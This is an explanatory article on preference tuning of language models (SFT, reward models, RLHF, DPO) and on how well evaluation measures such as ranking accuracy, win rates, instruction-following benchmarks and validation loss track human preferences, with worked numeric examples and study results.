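# Measuring how well preference-tuned language models match what people prefer

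## How preference tuning works and what there is to measure

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers first train the model on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model continues text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question is often a poor answer. Preference tuning trains the model further on judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. These judgements come from people, or from another model that stands in for them.

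Developers use comparisons because nobody can write an exact formula for what people want from an answer. For this reason, Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preference data a proxy signal. The lack of a formula also makes a tuned model hard to check, because developers have to rely on indirect measures, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

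### From a prompt to a preference pair

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) described an early version of the method for language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the method to turn OpenAI's text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows requests. One of their illustrative prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career, and this section uses it to walk through the process.

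The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A contractor writes a good answer to the career prompt, and the developers train the model to reproduce it token by token. OpenAI had about 40 contractors and about 13,000 training prompts for this step. For a prompt x and an example answer y of T tokens, the loss is

L_SFT = −(1/T) · ln π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is low when the model finds the contractor's answer unsurprising.

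In the second step, the model writes several answers to the career prompt, and a contractor ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six preference pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Each pair consists of the prompt, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for "winner", l for "loser").

To get from pairs to a score, most methods rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

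P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. The formula is a stronger assumption than it may look. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real people's preferences may not follow this pattern.

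A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually take the SFT model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise

L_RM = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the pairs. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's.

### RLHF

With a reward model in hand, the developers can do without further human labels for a while. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes a fresh answer to the career prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. InstructGPT's developers used PPO (proximal policy optimization) for this, on 31,000 prompts. The objective is to maximise

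E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of answers that the model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model from which training started. Its size is the KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

again averaged over answers that the tuned model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the tuned model puts its probability on answers that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes both a constant β and one that changes during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value.

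Training includes a KL penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a particular range of answers. Far outside that range, the score can keep rising while the answers get no better or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) uses the penalty partly to keep the tuned model's summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

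### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, follows from the RLHF objective in a few lines. For any reward r, the model that maximises the objective is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's probability under the reference model is multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows why this distribution is the optimum. The objective can be rearranged into the KL divergence between π and this distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same.

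Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the Z(x) term is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities under two language models. Putting the model in training, π, in the place of π_opt gives the DPO loss for a pair:

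L_DPO = −ln σ(β · ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The quantity β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the answer's implicit reward. It is positive if tuning made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable.

According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), the derivation of an exact match between reward and optimal model assumes a "tabular" model, one that can set the probability of each answer independently. A neural network cannot do that, because changing its weights to adjust the probability of one answer also shifts the probabilities of others.

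At the start of DPO training, the loss is the same on every pair, whether the reference model favours the preferred answer or strongly favours the rejected one. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, the reference model is by default the model as it was before DPO began. The tuned model therefore starts out identical to the reference model, so both ratios equal 1, both implicit rewards equal 0, and the loss is −ln σ(0) = −ln ½ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A sample log in walkinglabs' *Training Metrics*, a set of course notes, shows a loss of 0.682 after five steps and 0.654 after ten.

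Each training step then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that this effect is stronger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected answer. Their experiments covered three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, models continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than the other methods tested at every level of KL divergence. Summaries of Reddit posts have no true reward, so the researchers had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries with human-written ones. GPT-4 chose DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

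DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO keeps drawing new answers from the model as it changes. DPO is simpler and takes less compute. Lambert names several 2025 models whose developers used it or a close variant, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. He considers it a way to get a solid model, but not the best one.

### Four measures on one example

Suppose the developers hold back one pair for the career prompt. Answer A, the preferred one, gives five concrete steps in 40 tokens. Answer B gives five ways of saying "stay positive" in 30 tokens. The log-probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.1.

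| | Answer A (preferred) | Answer B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −60 | −56 |
| Log-probability, tuned model | −61 | −59 |
| Change | −1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Validation loss is the training loss computed on data held out of training, so what it measures depends on the training method. If A is an example answer for SFT, its loss worsens slightly, from 60/40 = 1.50 under the reference model to 61/40 = 1.525 under the tuned one. The DPO validation loss on the pair improves, from 0.693 to −ln σ(−0.1 + 0.3) = 0.598.

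Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. A's implicit reward of −0.1 is higher than B's −0.3, so this pair counts as correct, even though tuning made both answers less probable. The same measure works for a separate reward model, using its explicit scores instead of implicit rewards.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the tuned model itself gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Here the pair counts as wrong, because −61 is lower than −59. B was about 55 times as probable as A under the reference model and is still about 7 times as probable under the tuned model. A short proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that DPO raises the odds of the preferred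 answer relative to the reference model's odds. If those odds start out against the preferred answer, training has to overcome them before the pair counts as correct.

A longer answer tends to have a lower total probability just because it contains more tokens, so Chen and colleagues also report a version that divides by length. A scores higher on that version, with −1.53 per token against −1.97. They warn that this version may mean little in practice, since it is unclear how one would draw answers from length-adjusted probabilities.

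The win rate needs neither A nor B. The tuned model writes a new answer to the career prompt, a fixed comparison model writes another, and a judge picks one. If the judge picks the tuned model's answer on 58 prompts out of 100, the win rate is 58%. In the notation of Zhang and Ranganath,

win rate = E[P(y preferred to y_0 | x)]

where the average runs over the prompts, over answers y from the tuned model and over answers y_0 from the comparison model. They also prove that, under conditions they consider basic, only some form of win rate can evaluate a model from preference data alone.

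### Stored answers and the model's own answers

Reward accuracy, ranking accuracy and both validation losses score answers that already exist in a file. Such measures are called off-policy ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts). A win rate is on-policy because it scores answers that the model has just written. Scoring stored answers takes little work, because the developers run the model over the text once and need no new judgements, whereas a win rate needs new judgements every time the model changes.

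Any particular 40-token answer is improbable, so A and B together account for a tiny share of the answers the tuned model could give to the career prompt. The four log-probabilities in the table do not show whether the probability that A and B lost went to better answers or to nonsense. Chen and colleagues note that a model could classify stored pairs very well and still write poor text. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because users receive answers drawn from the tuned model's probabilities, not from its ratio to the reference model. They do not recommend either as a measure of quality.

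Developers and researchers have a longer list of candidates than these, and it divides along the same line.

| Candidate | What it computes | Answers it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | Share of questions with known solutions that the model gets right | Mostly the model's own |
| Instruction-following tests | Share of explicit requirements, such as a word limit, that answers meet | The model's own |
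| Validation loss | The SFT or DPO training loss on held-out data | Stored |
| Reward accuracy | Share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher reward | Stored |
| Ranking accuracy | Share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher probability | Stored |
| Reward-model score | Average reward of the model's answers | The model's own |
| KL divergence | Distance from the reference model | The model's own |
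| Human win rate | How often people choose the model's answer over a comparison model's | The model's own |
| LLM-judge win rate | The same, with a language model as the judge | The model's own |
| Rubric score | How many listed criteria an answer meets, in a judge's view | The model's own |
| Behavioural tests | How often answers show a particular trait, such as flattery | The model's own |
| Internal measures | Quantities computed from activity inside the network | Either |

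### Preferred by whom, on which prompts, against what

Preference quality is the extent to which a model writes answers that the people concerned would prefer. To measure it, an evaluator has to decide who those people are, which prompts they see, and which answers the model's are compared with. In Zhang and Ranganath's definition of preference data, the evaluator chooses the prompts and both competing models, and only the preferences are outside the evaluator's control.

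Ouyang and colleagues are frank about whose preferences InstructGPT reflects. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had a single labeller, which left many disagreements undetected. They followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote, and had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted. Those instructions changed between training, when the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, and the final evaluation, when they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same people could therefore rate a model well under one set of instructions and less well under the other.

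The prompts came from customers of OpenAI's Playground, an online interface that people could join from a waiting list, which OpenAI had seeded with its own employees. These customers did not always want what their users wanted. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that maximises the time users spend on a platform. They also suspected that prompts written for earlier InstructGPT models would put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the evaluation on prompts written for GPT-3. The results did not change much, though the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

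The choice of comparison model had a larger effect. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples to help it follow instructions. For their main charts, the researchers compared every model with the largest SFT model because it performed near the middle of the group.

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of how well a model matches people's preferences. Chen and colleagues call the evaluation of preference-tuned models "under-specified and multi-dimensional", and Ouyang and colleagues doubt that any system could match everyone's preferences at once. Even one person's preferences may be unstable. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course describes how preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can run in a circle on complex questions.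 If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce those preferences, because the Bradley-Terry formula would need each answer to have a higher reward than the next one in the circle.

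## What capability and instruction-following benchmarks show about preference

Developers can run capability benchmarks and instruction-following tests without collecting new human judgements, so both are attractive substitutes for preference data if the models with the best scores also give the answers people prefer. Studies of whether they do have reached conflicting results, partly because they compared different sets of models and counted different things as preferences.

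### Questions with a fixed answer

MMLU-Pro and GPQA consist of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, each with one correct option. One way to score them is to let the model write an answer and have a program look for the letter it chose. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RSI Arena* with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. They gave the model each question eight times with the options in different orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it ended with a line containing "Answer:" and the right letter.

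Alternatively, the evaluator computes the probability that the model gives to each option and treats the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write anything. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) scored most of its benchmarks this way. This method resembles the stored-answer measures of the previous section more than it resembles a test of what a model writes.

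Both methods score only the choice of option, so a curt, rambling or condescending explanation earns full marks if the letter is right. A refusal earns nothing, even when refusing was sensible. Scoring written answers also penalises formatting slips that few users would care about. One model that Huang and colleagues tested left out the "Answer:" line in 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3% on GPQA, although it got 59.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions right.

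Benchmark results also depend on how the model is accessed. Developers usually run benchmarks through an API, the interface for other programs, while most people use a chat product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) ranked the same systems both ways on nine benchmarks and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.11 on MMLU and 0.07 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some of the low values may come from systems with nearly equal scores, since small changes in score can reorder them.

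### Instructions that a program can check

The best-known instruction-following test is IFEval. According to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), it has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as word limits and required keywords. For each type, a short program checks whether an answer complies.

Suppose the career prompt from the previous section also asked for exactly five bullet points in under 100 words. Answer A, which gives five concrete steps, would pass a check for that instruction. Answer B, which says "stay positive" in five different ways, would also pass, as would five short bullet points on an unrelated topic such as gardening. A refusal would fail this check, but it could easily pass a check for an instruction to avoid commas.

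Evaluators usually report four versions of the IFEval score, which *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages into one. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the model met every instruction, and the instruction-level score is the share of all instructions that it met. An answer that meets two of three instructions earns nothing at the prompt level and two thirds at the instruction level. Each score has a strict version, which checks the answer as written, and a loose version, which also checks it without its first or last line and without certain font markers. The loose version avoids failing an answer just because it opens with a line like "Sure, here are five ideas".

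In the same paper, training on a smaller, better set of examples raised scores on knowledge and answer-quality benchmarks, but training on all the data gave the best IFEval scores. Capability and instruction-following scores can thus move separately, even before people's preferences are considered.

A high IFEval score may also be weak evidence that a model follows instructions outside the test. For *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built a new test, IFBench, by writing 58 new types of instruction and attaching them to 300 real user requests. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters, but strong models of the time such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of instruction. IFBench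 scores have since risen. Huang and colleagues measured 74.7% for a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model with its reasoning mode switched on.

Other successors include more constraints in each prompt or check more kinds of requirement. *LIFT* (2026) lists one with up to 20 constraints per prompt, and adds its own constraints on content and on particular parts of an answer. But harder constraints can conflict with the request. One example from Pyatkin and colleagues is a prompt for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A usable recipe will almost certainly fail this check, though a list of unrepeated words can pass.

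### Comparisons across many models

The most favourable evidence for benchmarks comes from Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They wanted to know which benchmarks track a model's progress on open-ended tasks, such as giving career advice. They studied the four Llama 2 Chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters), all trained with SFT and RLHF. Paid annotators compared each model's answers with GPT-3.5's on a seven-point scale, across 11,291 single-turn samples and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three of the 2,104 annotators rated each comparison. The researchers then correlated the average ratings in each of 55 categories with scores on 160 benchmarks.

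Most of the correlations between benchmark scores and human ratings were strongly positive, especially for parts of MMLU and for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. But on safety and adversarial prompts, human ratings tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into harmful or dishonest answers, or that the safety measures may be poor. Ratings for help with language and for open questions had no relation to most benchmarks.

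The study has many annotators but only four models, so each correlation uses only four data points. The models differ mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate. Two unrelated rankings of four models would also agree perfectly one time in 24. The researchers found that three underlying dimensions account for the whole pattern of correlations, but four data points cannot produce more than three. They also predicted each model's ratings well using a formula fitted to the other three, but they warn against reading much into this because the sample is so small.

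In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) started from 4,576 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, 4,364 of which had complete results. They had no human votes, so they ranked the models by scoring their answers to the IFEval prompts with a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness. They then tried to reproduce that ranking using the leaderboard's other five benchmarks, which contain 21,065 questions.

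For models with 70 billion parameters or more, the plain benchmark average had a rank correlation of only 0.154 with the helpfulness ranking. The margin of error was 0.165, so the correlation may have been zero. The best of the 52 individual tasks reached 0.492.

Gutierrez and colleagues then gave every question its own weight. If x_im is model i's result on question m and w_m is the question's weight, the model's new score is

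s_i = Σ_m w_m · x_im

The researchers found the weights using the loss that trains a reward model, but they compared pairs of whole models instead of pairs of answers. They fitted the weights on models below 70 billion parameters and tested them on the larger ones. The correlation rose from 0.154 to 0.707.

So the individual questions contain information about the ranking that is lost in the plain average. The amount depends on the reward model, though. The 0.707 is for one called ArmoRM. When a reward model based on GPT-2 ranked the same answers for helpfulness, the plain average had a correlation of 0.044 and the reweighted average only 0.333, barely above the best single task at 0.306. These "preferences" are also reward model scores for answers to prompts full of word limits and keyword rules, which are not typical of what people ask.

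Reweighting also takes a lot of data. Gutierrez and colleagues needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to get good results. Twenty well-chosen models would often have been enough, but the researchers found no way to identify them in advance. They concede that someone who already has a reliable preference ranking may have little need for a new benchmark, and they present the method mainly as a tool for studying where benchmarks fail.

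For newer systems that search the web and write research reports, *DR-Arena* (2026) reports negative correlations between two fixed benchmarks and Search Arena, a public site where people vote on such systems' answers. The paper uses these correlations to promote a rival method, which it tested on only six systems.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made InstructGPT, one of the earliest preference-tuned models, worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, even though their labellers clearly preferred its answers. It scored lower on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this an "alignment tax", a loss of capability in exchange for answers that people like better.

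To remedy this, they mixed the RLHF updates with further training on the original pretraining text. This reduced the drops in score on all of these benchmarks without making labellers like the answers less. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. A larger KL penalty worked less well.

The tax is very small in some later models. Pyatkin and colleagues give scores for successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The last row of the table shows the DPO version after they trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each instruction that a program could confirm it had followed.

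| Tülu 3 version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| After DPO and instruction training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate judged by a language model. DPO nearly tripled that win rate, while it lowered the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, by one point and raised the mathematics and knowledge scores. A developer who followed only the capability benchmarks would have seen an improvement, but not how much the answers had changed.

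Instruction training had the reverse effect. IFEval rose by 11 points and IFBench by 19, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 12. Anyone choosing a version by its IFEval score would pick the one in the last row, even though its answers won much less often than the DPO version's. Pyatkin and colleagues observe that models trained this way tend to prioritise the constraint over the task, and suggest adding a preference reward model's score to the training signal. No people judged these answers, so the judge may have penalised something users would not mind.

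### Different tunings of one base model

Model size may explain why these results differ. Larger models tend to know more and write better answers, so benchmark scores and preference ratings rise together when size varies. Models tuned from the same base are all the same size, and tuning may change the tone, length and judgement of their answers without changing what they can do. If so, benchmark scores and preference ratings should be only weakly correlated among these models.

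The results of Gutierrez and colleagues do not clearly fit this account. If size creates the correlation, the correlation should grow as the range of sizes widens. The correlation between the plain average and ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking was 0.154 among models with at least 70 billion parameters, 0.331 among those with at least 30 billion, and 0.245 among those with at least 13 billion. It did not rise steadily, and the margins of error overlap.

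Sainz and colleagues compared 18 versions of Llama 3.1, all with 8 billion parameters, trained on different combinations of Basque text and of instructions in English and Basque. About 1,680 Basque speakers contributed 12,890 preferences. Benchmarks in Basque had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the ranking from these preferences, so the two can be strongly correlated even among models of the same size. The versions differed most in their Basque skills, which these benchmarks tested directly. English benchmarks did not correlate significantly with the preferences, and neither did Spanish ones on average.

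In two of their comparisons, even the Basque benchmarks did not match voters' preferences. Among versions of Llama's instruction-tuned model that were trained further on Basque text, adding instruction data raised the human rating by almost 100 points, equivalent to winning roughly 64% of votes instead of 50%, but barely changed the benchmark scores. Of the two commercial models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4o on all nine Basque benchmarks used for both, but voters rated GPT-4o higher.

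None of the new Basque versions went through preference tuning. The closest test on recent models is by Huang and colleagues, in October 2026. Ten AI agents each turned the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model into an assistant. All ten used SFT, and six followed it with DPO or a similar method. Visitors to a website and a conference then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers summarised each model's results on 12 benchmarks as "progress". This is the median share of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant that the model had closed.

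In the first round, progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. However, three of the 12 benchmarks, WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge, use a language model to grade chat answers, so they already contain a stand-in for human judgement. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.5, and with ten models, anything below about 0.65 could be chance. The first-round result therefore doesn't clearly contradict the idea that the link is weak within one base model.

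The individual benchmarks varied widely. The values below for IFBench and MMLU-Pro are calculated from the published scores and ratings, and Huang and colleagues report the others.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, graded by a language model | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat answers, graded by a language model | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
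| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 0.77 |
| IFBench | Checkable instructions | 0.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.26 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

GPQA's high correlation is partly due to formatting. Two models that voters disliked also left out the "Answer:" line on most questions, and excluding both models lowers the correlation to 0.64. One of them had by far the best AIME score, 66.7% against 21.7% for NVIDIA's assistant. It reasoned at great length, which helped with mathematics, but in the arena it sometimes reached its output limit before answering.

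In a second round, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The correlation between benchmark progress and the adjusted human ratings fell to 0.30. The changes in the two measures between rounds had a correlation of −0.19, which is effectively no relation with ten models. One model gained 172 points with voters, relative to NVIDIA's assistant, and four points of benchmark progress. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Another model gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 on the benchmarks, mostly because it stopped ending its answers in the required format. Its GPQA score fell from 48.3% to 4.7%.

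The ratings were also closer together in the second round, with 132 points between the best and worst of the ten models, compared with 208 in the first. A typical rating was uncertain by about 40 points either way, and small differences are harder to rank, so some of the drop in correlation may be noise. Still, the two rounds suggest that benchmarks can separate competent models from weak or broken ones, even at a single size, but are much less useful for choosing among competent ones.

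That conclusion rests on ten models with one training run each, and the agents chose their own SFT data, system prompts and sampling settings as well as their preference tuning. None of these studies ran the cleaner experiment, which would start from one SFT model, vary only the preference pairs, β or the length of training, and collect both benchmark scores and human votes for every version.

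## Validation loss in supervised fine-tuning

Preference tuning normally starts from an SFT model. Developers train this model for several epochs (passes through the example answers) and save checkpoints (copies of the model) along the way. Many then use the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which here means the SFT loss on held-out example answers. Several studies have found that this checkpoint comes too early in training, while others report that loss predicts quality well. The results conflict largely because the studies compared models that differed in different ways.

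### One reference answer at a time

The SFT loss averages the negative log-probability of each token in a reference answer, given the prompt and the reference's earlier tokens. The model never continues text it generated itself, and the calculation uses no other answers.

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, one of which is the reference. For simplicity, assume each answer is a single token.

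| | Reference answer | Other good answer | Wrong answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −ln 0.5 = 0.693 |
| Model Q | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −ln 0.6 = 0.511 |

Model P is always right and model Q is wrong 40% of the time, but Q has the lower validation loss. This is because P gives half its probability to a good answer that isn't the reference, and that half does nothing to lower the loss.

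The result depends on how the reference writers choose their answers. If they chose the other good answer half the time, Q would do far worse, because an answer with zero probability has infinite loss. More generally, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) notes that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the source of the example answers to the model. The average loss is therefore lowest for a model that gives each answer as often as the writers would, including their weaker answers. People will like such a model's answers about as much as they like the writers' own.

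The loss is also a poor measure of how a model would start an answer. Suppose the reference for the career prompt is a tidy list of five steps, and a model would normally respond with a rambling paragraph. Its loss is high on the first token or two of the list. After that, it is continuing a list that has already been started, and it may predict the rest fairly well. The high loss at the start has little effect on the average over 40 tokens, even though the model would never have begun the list itself.

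This matters more in long tasks, where an early mistake can put a model in a situation that no example covers. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* trains agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, on the work of a stronger "teacher" model. On a task that involves searching for answers, adding short teacher continuations of the agent's own unfinished attempts gave better results than adding more complete teacher demonstrations, and cost 20% less. Validation loss on complete demonstrations tests a model only in situations the teacher reached.

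### Training past the lowest loss

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs and found that validation loss showed overfitting after the first. Despite this overfitting, further epochs raised both the reward model's score and the labellers' ratings, so the researchers used the reward model's score to choose the final SFT model.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with much less data. The researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on held-out text rose during training, and so did ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers. The researchers therefore picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts, instead of relying on perplexity. In 65% of comparisons, crowd workers judged its answers at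 least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The study did not compare it with the checkpoint that had the lowest perplexity, so it doesn't show how much difference picking by hand made.

The most detailed evidence comes from O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They work at Baseten, which tunes open models for business customers, and used four customers' datasets, each with 5,000 training examples. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen3 and one Llama, for one, two, four or eight epochs, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They measured validation loss, IFEval score, and a language-model judge's score on the customer's task.

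Validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs in every combination of model, method and dataset, then rose through epoch eight, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Over the same period, the judged score held steady or went up. O'Neill and colleagues warn against using validation loss alone to decide when to stop training, although they also summarise the result more cautiously, saying that the judged score did not improve after two epochs.

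IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half the combinations. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base scored 0.78 before tuning, but after full fine-tuning on a customer-support dataset it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. On the information-extraction tasks, scores were already low and stayed flat. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that this decline in general ability should limit the number of epochs. A developer who stopped at the lowest validation loss would have avoided much of the decline, but partly by luck, because the held-out examples came from the same narrow task as the training data.

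One extra run on the support data used a constant learning rate (the size of each training step) for eight epochs instead of lowering it towards the end. Its validation loss was 0.13, almost the same as the 0.14 in the normal eight-epoch run. Its IFEval score was only 0.15, compared with 0.39 for the normal run, and its task score was lower too. The two models behaved very differently despite having nearly identical loss, though this is only one run.

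### How loss can rise without worse answers

One likely reason is overconfidence. In a hypothetical reference answer of 100 tokens, 90 are fairly predictable, and the other ten are words the writer picked from several suitable ones. Early in training, the model gives each predictable token a probability of 0.9 and each of the writer's chosen words 0.2. After more epochs, it gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

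| | 90 predictable tokens | 10 open choices | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.256 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 |

The loss rises by 84%, almost entirely because of ten words that the model would replace with suitable alternatives. If the model already favoured those alternatives early on, its most probable answer may not have changed.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, observed this kind of change in pretraining. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens and tracked the loss it assigned to each option in multiple-choice questions. Once the model began to overfit, the loss rose on both the correct and the incorrect options, but faster on the incorrect ones, so accuracy kept improving. For written answers, they offer only the hypothesis that overconfidence about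 inessential tokens does little harm to the whole answer. This fits the results from SFT, though none of these studies tested it there directly.

Overconfidence should do more harm where variety matters. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming solutions and measured pass@100, the share of problems that at least one of 100 attempts solves. On one benchmark, validation loss was 0.409, 0.389 and 0.444 after the first three epochs, and pass@100 was 0.957, 0.963 and 0.955, so the epoch with the lowest loss had the highest score. On a second benchmark, the lowest-loss epoch tied for the highest score. These results only weakly favour loss, because the first benchmark has about 160 problems and the first two epochs' scores differ by one problem.

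### What choosing by loss costs

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measured how much accuracy developers lose by using validation loss to choose a checkpoint, and how much they gain by using other rules. The tasks were mathematics and commonsense questions with fixed answers, so the results concern accuracy, not preference. Across 75 training runs, a run's best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 percentage points. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than keeping the last one.

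They then tested two alternatives that use the model's own answers. One picks the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. The other picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer across all checkpoints, so it needs no answer key. The table shows accuracy relative to the final checkpoint, in percentage points, for 60 mathematics runs and 12 new commonsense runs.

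| Rule for choosing a checkpoint | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 | −0.96 |
| Most correct answers | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.15 | +0.12 |

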